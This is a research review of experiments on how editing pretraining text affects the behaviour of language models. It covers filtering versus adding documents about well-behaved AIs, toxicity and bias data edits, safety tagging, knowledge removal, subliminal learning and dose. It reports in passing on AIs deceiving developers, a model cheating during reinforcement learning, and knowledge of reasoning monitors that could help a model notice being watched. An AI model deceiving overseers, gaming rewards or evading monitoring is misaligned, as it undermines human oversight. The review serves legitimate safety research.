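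Accuracy on two tests fell by more than the average, and by more than a commercial developer would accept. With counterexamples throughout, it fell from 85% to 74% on a set of easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 50%.

However, some evidence suggests that the content of the documents did not cause the losses. The model with misaligned documents did just as badly on physical reasoning, at 54%. The model with both filtering and counterexamples still scored 66% on that test, but dropped from 35% to 24% in mathematics. Since the losses appeared on different tests for different models, they look more like variation between training runs. Tice and colleagues also note that the makers of the web corpus had tuned it for good scores on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might lower those scores.

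### Should a developer filter as well?

Tice and colleagues do not think the extra gain from filtering an enormous corpus justifies the complexity or the risk of losing useful text. Kyle O'Brien, one of the authors, later wrote that filtering produced a modest improvement in a simple test, but that adding documents helped so much more that the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

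There is also a case for doing both. Developers repeatedly tell a model during post-training that it is an AI, and a more capable model will find more evidence of this, so the AI characters in its training text may influence it more as models improve. AI safety research has an especially high concentration of bad characters because so much of it describes AIs that scheme against people. No single safeguard is reliable, so advocates of doing both want developers to combine many imperfect ones. Even a slight reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would be worthwhile, and they argue that changing the training data takes little effort compared with inventing a new alignment method.

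The point about cost is convincing for addition but not for deletion. The counterexamples cost a few thousand dollars, and a developer can add them to a model that has already finished pretraining. Deleting documents from the pretraining corpus requires pretraining the model again from scratch. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the study, has since moved away from full pretraining runs, partly because AI companies advised it that changes to midtraining are easier to adopt. A developer could filter only the midtraining text, but the model would already have trained on the offending documents in the much larger pretraining corpus.

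For someone who intends to add counterexamples anyway, the relevant figure is the improvement from filtering on top of them, which was 2 to 5 points before post-training and close to nothing afterwards. The 14-point improvement came from filtering an otherwise unedited corpus, so it doesn't apply to this decision. The argument for combining safeguards is strongest when each one catches something the others miss. There is little sign of that here, though it might still be true of behaviour that these questions do not cover.

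Broad filtering may have drawbacks that the benchmarks would not measure. A model trained on almost no text about AI risk would be a poor assistant for researchers and officials who work on the subject. It might also be worse at recognising its own mistakes. For example, if it found a way to cheat during reinforcement learning, it would have less basis to infer that its developers would object.

Filtering makes more sense when the concern is what a model knows. Tice and colleagues point to detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Adding stories about honest AIs would not remove that knowledge. O'Brien raises a similar concern about detailed post-mortems of an incident involving OpenAI, which will end up in future models' training text unless someone removes them, though he is unsure how much they would help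 a misaligned model.

Tice and colleagues think the best approach in some cases may be to add good examples, put existing accounts of misaligned AIs in a better context, and delete only the most harmful material. That would require a far more precise filter than a list of 685 terms.

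## What does deleting, keeping or rewriting toxic and biased text do?

Developers were filtering toxic and prejudiced text out of training corpora well before anyone tried removing stories about treacherous AIs, so toxicity and bias have a longer experimental record. Deleting toxic text makes a freshly pretrained model less toxic, but in some experiments it also left the finished model harder to correct or easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. Keeping the text, rewriting it or labelling it as bad has sometimes worked better.

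### Both edits on one small corpus

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested both adding text to a corpus and deleting text from it, with a control for each. They used small models similar to BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The corpus has about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard or read by the age of 13, and includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. One training run takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so they could train a new model for every version of the corpus.

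The bias tests used pairs of sentences or phrases, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so an unbiased model scores 50. The performance tests covered grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

To add counterexamples, they used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word, with the gender swapped. Suppose a corpus has three sentences about male engineers and one about a female engineer. The copies add three sentences about female engineers and one about a male engineer, which makes four of each. Nobody has to decide which sentences are stereotypes. The copies made the corpus about 59% larger. The model trained on it learned some grammar more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and it ended up clearly less biased than the model trained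 on the original corpus. Duplicating the same number of random sentences slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction in bias came from swapping the genders. Repeating the experiment from four random starting points gave similar results.

Deleting the 3.39% of sentences that automatic classifiers flagged as toxic or hateful also reduced bias significantly, and it lowered performance slightly. When Trhlik and colleagues deleted the same number of harmless sentences instead, performance fell just as much but bias fell less.

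They also had a larger language model rephrase each toxic sentence "without changing its meaning", and dropped the few it could not clean up. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the larger model may have brought its own style and biases into the corpus. The instruction to preserve meaning may also have kept stereotypes in the text, only in politer words.

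The method that reduced bias most combined deletion and addition. Another language model rewrote the corpus in short passages, replacing references to gender or race with randomly chosen ones. It changed 85% of the passages. Bias fell further than with swapped copies and performance improved, perhaps because the replacements were more varied and covered race as well as gender.

These results may not carry over to traits like deception. A fair model should treat men and women alike, and adding copies of the text with the genders swapped automatically creates that balance. But if a developer copied every story about an AI and reversed the AI's choice about whether to deceive, half the resulting stories would still show it deceiving someone. Counterexamples to deception have to outnumber the offending text, and someone has to decide what good behaviour looks like in each case. These models also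 had no post-training, which is the starting point of the case for keeping toxic text.

### Why keeping toxic text can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with a billion weights on C4, a cleaned web corpus, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training two models at each step. The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and an automatic rating service scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

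Before any correction, more 4chan generally meant more toxic output. With 10% 4chan, the score rose from 41 to 50 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, and from 31 to 46 on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. But once Li and colleagues tried to correct the models, the ones with 4chan came out less toxic:

| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
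|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Training on example conversations | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each probe learned to tell toxic text from harmless text using that head's activity. The researchers then picked 30 heads and, at every step of generation, pushed those heads' activity in the direction the probes associated with harmless text.

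Subtracting a toxicity direction from a model's activity works well only if that direction represents toxicity and little else. Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Let v_i be the direction for feature i, a vector of length 1. Subtracting α·v_i changes the activity along another feature's direction, v_j, by −α(v_i·v_j), which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature, max |v_i·v_j|. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

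They tested how entanglement depends on training data in a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, where that minimum is 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the usual level of about 0.8 as their share of the data grew. By analogy, a model trained on very clean text might represent toxicity along nearly the same direction as something common and harmless, such as slang. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also damage its use of slang.

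Evidence from the larger models supports part of this account. Probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none. But more of its heads had very accurate probes, which matters more because steering relies on the best heads. Weak steering also made the model with 10% 4chan data less toxic than medium steering made the clean model, and it did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

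However, strong steering raised the penalty on ordinary text by 0.61 in the model trained with 4chan data and by only 0.28 in the clean one. If toxicity had a cleaner direction in the 4chan model, the same steering strength should have done less damage there. The same nominal strength may not push both models equally hard, but the result suggests that toxicity became easier to steer without necessarily becoming easier to isolate.

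Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan in the training data rose to 10%. It increased again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models. Even at 10%, the toxic text improved the results of ordinary training on example conversations by at most two or three points. It also helped only modestly against an automated search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the search succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan and 46% against the clean one.

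Tice and colleagues applied this idea to their model trained on misaligned documents, but the analogy is weak for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues had thousands of labelled examples of toxicity to steer with, while most post-training data contains little about AIs deceiving their developers, so it may not affect that trait at all. Second, an ordinary web corpus already contains many stories about hostile AIs, so a model trained on it probably represents them clearly without extra documents.

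### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

A developer can also keep the subject matter of harmful text but change how the model learns it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several ways of doing this in models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) and treated each page according to its score.

They rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 to explain the sensitive material and put it in context. For example, the caption of a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they were wrong. They turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education,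 so that the lesson would not be tied to conversations.

The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests as Maini and colleagues added each ingredient:

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unedited web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |

Before the test, they gave every model the same safety training and then trained it further on school mathematics problems. Immediately after the safety training, all the models refused almost everything, which hid the differences between them. The mathematics problems contained nothing harmful, but training on them undid much of the safety training in the model pretrained on ordinary web text, and this exposed the differences.

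Deletion alone made the model about five points worse than leaving the text unedited. Maini and colleagues think that a model with no experience of unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Rewriting then more than made up the loss, whereas Trhlik and colleagues found that rewriting had only a small effect. However, Trhlik and colleagues removed offensive wording and preserved the meaning, while Maini and colleagues added an explanation of what was wrong.

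The table cannot show how effective each ingredient would be alone, because each row includes everything above it except the unedited text. The refusals also closely resemble the test, in which a user makes a harmful request and the right answer is to decline. The moral education articles are better evidence that the effect extends beyond one format, because they lowered the rate by another five points, though they came from the same dialogues. General ability hardly changed, with average scores on standard benchmarks within one point of each other.

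Finally, Maini and colleagues tagged harmful text by inserting a special marker at random places, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. They never put the marker in harmless text, so the model learned to predict it wherever the surrounding text was harmful. A developer can use these predictions to avoid harmful output. As the model writes, a program can check how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation, discard the half where it is most likely, and choose among the rest in the usual way.

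With tagging in pretraining, the success rate of harmful requests fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the markers were added only during later fine-tuning. This comparison supports making such changes early, at least when the model will receive further training unrelated to safety.

Tagging goes back to Korbak and colleagues, who in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) trained models to associate text with scores for how well it matched human preferences. According to Maini and colleagues, this led to less toxic output than fine-tuning did in models with around 100 million weights. In the proportions formula, a label lets the model learn separate proportions for good and bad text. The offending documents stay in the corpus but count for less when the developer asks the model for good text.

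Labels don't always have much effect. Li and colleagues tested putting either a toxicity score or a short description, such as "This is a non-toxic post", in front of the text. Asking for non-toxic text then lowered the score on Toxigen from 41 to about 20, but on Real Toxicity Prompts it fell only from 31 to between 28 and 30. Labeling, like filtering, requires a classifier that can find the bad text, but mistakes do less harm because a harmless page with a wrong label is still in the corpus.

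### When the aim is ignorance

Deletion works much better when the developer wants the model not to know something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with questions on related but harmless knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge was unaffected.

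The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by existing post-training methods withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried the equivalent of adding counterexamples. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to include errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and added the rewritten papers late in training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. One possible reason is that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers. Another is that the language model rewrote each paper separately, without a consistent false account behind them all, unlike documents that start from the same universe context.

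So the two edits rank in the opposite order from the one Tice and colleagues found for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to work it out. A model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request, and it can learn to do either from almost any text about people. Tice and colleagues' filtered model may have learned about honesty in a similar way, from text that was not about AI. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model from Maini and colleagues did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one.

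Deleting training text has limits even when the goal is to remove knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, models trained on the filtered data used it well, so an assistant that can search the web may find what its developer deleted.

A filter can also work on individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases in each document. In the more effective version, they replaced these with a blank marker that the model was not trained to predict. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

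They then tested whether ignorance of a topic makes a model harder to control, as the work on toxicity would suggest. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

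Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeded because medical words were unfamiliar to it, so it only had to refuse when it met unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so a model cannot recognise it this way. The method has limits even in medicine, because the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

Deception resembles toxicity in this respect. A story where an AI hides a file from its developers can use nearly the same words as a story where it hands the file over. A token filter would have to remove the AI's choice, which may be spread over a whole scene, and the remaining text might still make that choice easy to guess.

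### Traits that a filter cannot see

A filter can miss text when only a small part of it is relevant. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, although its training text was meant to be in English. A finer filter can in principle catch such phrases. But text can also pass on a trait without any visible sign of it, and a finer filter cannot fix that.

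Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, they train one model, the teacher, to prefer a certain animal and have it write lists of numbers. They remove anything that mentions animals, then train a second model, the student, on what is left. The student comes to prefer the same animal. Earlier work suggested that the effect might occur only when both models start from the same weights, which would make it a minor problem for anyone combining text from many sources.

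Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference even when the two did not begin as the same model. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small open model that exists in several versions. When the teacher and student began as the same model, the student's preference was stronger than that of every control model in 97% of runs, and the typical margin over its matched control was 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and read their pretraining text in a different order, the student's preference was stronger than every control's in 19% of runs, which is still far more often than chance would produce. The typical margin in those runs was less than one point, but the largest was 61 points. Preferences also passed between models with different designs.

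Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in the teacher's lists and drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, so their order carried no information. A person reading any of these lists would have no reason to object to it. In the small Pythia models, the random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models with a billion weights, they passed on 5% to 36%, so something else must carry more of the signal there.

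So far this concern applies mainly to text written by language models, which includes most counterexample documents and rewritten web pages. Deleting bad passages from that text may not remove every trait of the model that wrote it. Tang and colleagues cite two other groups who found that preferences can pass between different families of models through filtered prose.

Testing the writing model first would help but might not be enough. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on synthetic documents to prefer bears, then had each teacher grade a student model's predictions word by word instead of writing text for it. Teachers learned the preference about equally well whether it appeared at the beginning or the end of the documents, but they passed considerably more of it on to the student when it had appeared at the end.

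It is unclear how serious the risk is for dispositions. The experiments covered preferences for animals, trees and colours, and the student learned from a teacher that had been trained to have a strong preference. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. A few billion ordinary documents from many authors are a very different source from such a teacher. Still, a developer who adds text to change one disposition should check the model for other dispositions that the text never mentions.

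### Does filtering matter for larger models?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, questioned whether developers need to filter for quality. They trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and on versions of the same samples that had gone through five common filters. These filters removed pages that were repetitive, not in English or otherwise poor, and kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Small models did better on the filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough.

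Sufficiently large models benefited even from pages whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can handle bad text with components that do not interfere with those it uses for good text, while a small network has to use the same components for both. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that learns several kinds of text at once. Its avoidable error comes from patterns that do not fit into its limited number of dimensions, and this error falls to zero once the model has a dimension for each kind of text.

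They project that training on all of Common Crawl unfiltered would beat using one widely used filter at about 10^30 arithmetic operations of training. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, so quality filters remain useful for now.

Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict good text, not how they behave, so this result does not settle the question for dispositions. They also expect some text to do harm at any scale, such as text that wrongly answers a question the model will face. A model trained often enough on the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. The researchers found little such text when they checked a sample of Common Crawl against questions from a knowledge test.

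A model may or may not be able to separate stories about treacherous AIs from its other training text. If it treats them as fiction, a larger model should be better at keeping them apart from the rest. But if the prompt identifies the model only as an AI, the stories and the counterexamples are conflicting examples of how it might behave. Mohri and colleagues saw a small version of this problem with the shuffled pages. The extra pages improved prediction over whole documents but not at the first word, where the model has no earlier text to indicate whether the page is shuffled.

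Filtering can work better on larger models when the aim is to keep them from learning a subject. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on medical text widened as the models grew. This is compatible with the results on Common Crawl, because a larger model learns more from every kind of text, so deleting pages has a larger effect on what it learns, whether the pages are useful or dangerous.

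## How much added text is needed?

In the main experiment by Tice and colleagues, counterexamples made up about 1% of the corpus. They did not vary that share on its own, so a developer can't infer from the result how much text is enough. In other experiments, a few million tokens changed a model's answers, while 50 million had little effect on one small model. The effect depends on the amount of text, the size of the model, when in training the documents are added, and the examples that come after them.

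### Three ways to measure a dose

A developer can measure added text by its token count, its share of all the training text, or its size relative to the text that encourages the opposite disposition. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens, 5 billion in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining. That is 1% of the corpus and about a ninth of the 50 billion tokens that their filter flagged as about AI.

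The three measures imply different amounts of added text for a corpus ten times as large. If the number of tokens matters, the same documents are enough. If their share of the corpus matters, the developer needs ten times as many. If the amount of opposing text matters, the answer depends on what the larger corpus contains. Ten times as much web text would include roughly ten times as many stories about treacherous machines, but extra computer code would add hardly any.

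Baines and colleagues trained on every document four times and counted it each time, so their figure of "190 million tokens" represents 47.5 million tokens of distinct text. All token counts below for their experiments include these repeats.

### Early, late and concentrated text

Tice and colleagues also tried adding counterexamples at different stages. One model received them throughout pretraining and midtraining, another only in midtraining, and a third only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Half of those extra tokens were counterexamples and half were ordinary midtraining text. The table shows misalignment rates on the article questions. For comparison, the unedited model's rate was 45% as a base model and 35% after post-training.

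| Where the counterexamples went | Tokens | Share of the text at that point | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 6% | 24% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 50% | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, adding half a billion tokens of counterexamples late in training worked better than spreading eleven times as many throughout. After post-training, the model that saw counterexamples throughout did slightly better than the one that saw them only at the very end, and the midtraining-only model was well behind both. When the prompt called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, the throughout and very-end models tied at 9%, compared with 14% for the midtraining-only model. A developer could therefore get nearly all of the lasting benefit with a tenth of the text by adding it at the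 very end.

It is harder to tell why, because the models differ in more than one way. The first model received the same kind of midtraining text as the second, plus 5 billion tokens of counterexamples during pretraining. Those extra tokens did not improve the base model, but they seem to have helped the improvement last through post-training. Either the larger total or the earlier timing could explain this. No one trained a model with all 5.5 billion tokens in midtraining, which would help separate the two explanations.

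The second and third models received the same half-billion tokens, so the amount cannot explain the difference between them. The third received them later, at fifty times the concentration, and under a different schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. In midtraining, the rate fell gradually to zero over 50 billion tokens, with the counterexamples scattered throughout. In the final stage, it rose back to its midtraining peak and fell again within a billion tokens. Any of these differences could have made the documents more effective.

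Even half a billion tokens may be more than necessary. The base models usually reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining, which Tice and colleagues take as some evidence that much less text would be enough. At the first checkpoint, 8.4 billion tokens into midtraining, a model with a 1% share of counterexamples had received only about 84 million tokens of them in that stage. But midtraining also taught the models to answer multiple-choice questions, so part of the early change may come from learning the format.

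Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing more directly, though for harmful requests rather than for the behaviour of AIs. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from *Safety Pretraining*. One model received this material from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%. The latter two trained only on pages rated safe until then, and a fourth model trained only on such pages throughout.

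With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started on the special material after 20% or 60% of training, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. Starting later means using less of the special material, so here a smaller amount worked better than a larger one. When Sam and colleagues used the markers to discard risky continuations as the model wrote, starting at the beginning of training gave the best results, perhaps because the model had more practice at predicting the markers.

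Models given the text early also refused fewer harmless requests, and a simple classifier could more easily use their internal activity to tell safe text from harmful text. After further training on school mathematics, adding the text from the beginning or from 20% gave the safest results with ordinary generation. So the best time to add text depends on how the developer will use the model and what training will follow, as it did for the counterexamples.

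### Does the proportions formula predict the dose?

Adding counterexamples increases the total amount of text that bears on the choice but leaves the amount of misaligned text unchanged. If a model's behaviour followed the proportions in its training text, reducing the misaligned share from 44.7% to 9.2% would require the total to grow by a factor of 44.7/9.2, or about 4.9. The developer would need to add nearly four times as much text as was already there.

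Tice and colleagues added far less than that. If all the text their filter flagged was relevant to the choice, increasing that text by a ninth should have lowered the misalignment rate only to about 40%.

The obvious explanation is that most of the flagged text was irrelevant. The filter was designed to flag too much, and its most frequent triggers included "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks". A page on how to train a neural network does not show an AI deciding whether to deceive anyone. The formula would give 9% if the relevant text amounted to 1.4 billion tokens, or just under 3% of what the filter flagged. That seems quite possible, so overcounting could explain the whole gap for this model.

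It cannot explain the results for models given counterexamples late in training. By the same calculation, the corpus would need 78 million tokens of relevant text to produce the midtraining result, but only 10 million to produce the final-stage result. These models were trained on the same web text, so the three estimates should agree.

Assuming that later text counts for more only partly explains the results. If the relevant text is 1.4 billion tokens, each counterexample would have to count about 18 times in midtraining and about 140 times in the final stage. But the model with counterexamples throughout had as many in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining, so it should have done better. It did slightly worse, by three points, which could be chance variation in training, but there was no clear improvement.

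The formula also overestimates the effect of the misaligned documents. It predicts that adding 5.5 billion tokens of them to 1.4 billion tokens of relevant text would raise the misalignment rate to 89%, but the actual rate was 51%. Adding them only in the final stage produced a rate of 74%, still below the prediction. Documents about well-behaved AIs moved the model much further than the same amount of text about badly behaved ones.

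Two-answer tests can exaggerate a slight preference, so the counterexamples may have shifted the underlying probabilities less than the rates suggest. That would make the small effect of the misaligned documents even more puzzling. Opposing text may still matter, as the formula implies, but developers should not use the formula to calculate how much text to add.

### From one million to one billion tokens

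Baines and colleagues varied the amount of added text over a thousandfold range, in models with 4, 12, 27 and 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews, so that the models could not already know the rules. Under the charter, clerks assign runs without regard to price. A crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with more deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry number.

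For each dose, one model trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another trained on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. A control model trained only on ordinary text. The documents looked like office paperwork, such as incident reports, memos and meeting minutes. A language model checked each one for errors in the rules or the reasoning, and about a fifth failed this check or one of the others.

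All the models then trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary assistant conversations, followed by 8,192 examples of crew assignments. In every example, the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the models could learn the task without learning whether the motive was to follow the charter or to save money. In the test, the two motives led to different choices, and the charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average.

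The smallest model followed the charter 11% or 12% of the time with every amount of added text up to 50 million tokens, about the same as its controls. The documents still had some effect. When 2% of the later examples favoured the charter over price, the model with 50 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control.

Larger models responded to the added text, and the gains were greatest at low doses. The 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 18% of the time after 1 million tokens, no more than its control, and 65% after 50 million. The 27-billion-parameter model rose from 62% at 50 million tokens to 75% at 190 million, but its control also rose, from 26% to 43%. The largest model reached 90% at 190 million tokens and did no better at 1 billion (89%).

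Differences of about ten points between doses are hard to interpret because almost every figure comes from a single training run, and the control models' results varied a good deal even though the models differed mainly in how much ordinary text they received. The 110-billion model's result at 20 million tokens also comes from an earlier version of the training recipe. The clearest pattern is that a dose that has no effect in a 4-billion model can have a large effect in a 12-billion one.

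### What a few contrary examples can undo

The same documents had much less influence when the later examples contradicted them. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones where the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter called for. After 190 million tokens of charter documents, this change lowered the largest model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. The control model scored 5% with the same examples, so the documents still had a small effect. With a billion tokens of documents, the rate was 17%.

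The 164 examples are only 2% of the total, but they are the only ones that distinguish between the two motives, since the other 8,028 fit both equally well. All the evidence in the last stage of training about how to choose therefore favoured price, and it was in exactly the same format as the test. Documents describing how clerks behave are less direct evidence about the same decision.

The reverse experiment gave a less extreme result. The largest model trained on documents about cheap crews chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Adding 164 examples favouring the charter reduced that to 46%, and the model followed the charter in 38% of cases, compared with 77% for the control. This was the only case in which Baines and colleagues found that documents made a model significantly more resistant to contrary examples. A mixture with 10% of examples favouring each motive also removed most of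 the documents' influence, even though the opposing examples balanced each other.

Contrary examples also made the charter models more sensitive to price. With only ambiguous examples, the models kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. After training with the 164 contrary examples, they chose it less often as its price rose.

Assigning crews is very different from blackmail or deception, so Baines and colleagues repeated part of *Model Spec Midtraining*, which tests models in simulated agent tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on documents about the wanted behaviour and then on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its misalignment rate was 6%, compared with 44% when it was trained on the examples alone. When they reversed 2% of the examples to show bad behaviour, the rates rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. With 20% reversed,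 the rate with the documents reached 67%, the same as for a model trained on neither the documents nor the examples.

These results are more encouraging than those for the trading crews, because the documents still halved the misalignment rate when 2% of the examples were bad. A second model, Qwen3-32B, got worse more gradually. In both experiments, the quality of a few thousand later examples mattered more than a large increase in the number of documents. A developer may therefore gain more from checking the post-training data for contrary examples than from doubling the number of documents.

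### Rules that the examples never show

Developers hope that documents will cover situations that post-training leaves out. To test this, Baines and colleagues used documents that covered all seven of the charter's rules. Their post-training examples always favoured the charter but never depended on two of the rules, the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break on deferrals.

The control models learned the five demonstrated rules well from the examples alone. On the other two rules, 190 million tokens of documents raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%, but neither model became reliable.

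Some of that help came from worked cases in the documents. For example, one memo about a corrected assignment listed four crews tied on yearly runs and waiting time, and explained that Pearltide should get the run because it had the most deferrals. A matching memo discussed why clerks check deferrals before registry numbers, but didn't work through a decision. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models.

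They also removed the worked cases for every rule from the 12-billion model's documents, but kept the total at 50 million tokens. After it was given ambiguous examples, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases and 22% for the control. Removing the worked cases eliminated about two thirds of the benefit, so token counts from different experiments are hard to compare unless the documents are similar.

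A second experiment used "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Baines and colleagues tested eight rules described in the documents, and the coding examples used only four of them. Before training on the examples, the largest model used the other four rules in 75% of problems that called for them. After training on 1,024 rows of examples, it used them in 50%, even though the examples did not contradict those rules.

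More text made the rules last longer. With about 200 million tokens of documents, the model scored 75% at first and 50% after further training. With 40 million, the same model started at 41% and dropped to 11%. The larger amount of text therefore less than doubled the initial score but more than quadrupled the score after further training. A developer who tests the model only right after adding the documents could underestimate the value of adding more.

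The type of later training mattered too. Baines and colleagues midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat version. They then trained it on the ambiguous assignments, using either example answers or reinforcement learning. After training on example answers, the model with charter documents followed the charter more often than the control, by 34 points according to the main text and 20 according to the full results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the lead was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew.

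When the model could reason in writing first, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. It often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was disregarding them. Adding more text would address only the forgetting. In Python 4, by contrast, reinforcement learning with reasoning led the model to use the undemonstrated rules more, but only up to about 20%, while use of the demonstrated ones rose above 70%.

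Baines and colleagues note that AI companies probably have better methods than the public ones the study copied. Its results are still the best available evidence that adding a large amount of text does not guarantee a robust change.

### How many documents does a new belief take?

Changing a model's beliefs can take less text than changing its behavior. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a false claim. The model usually began to accept the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

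The number of documents needed depended on how plausible the claim was. With 10,000 documents, the model mostly accepted claims like "Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air." For claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity, acceptance kept rising with more documents. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted success fairly well. Before deciding how many counterexamples to write, a developer could similarly estimate the probability that a model assigns to AIs misbehaving.

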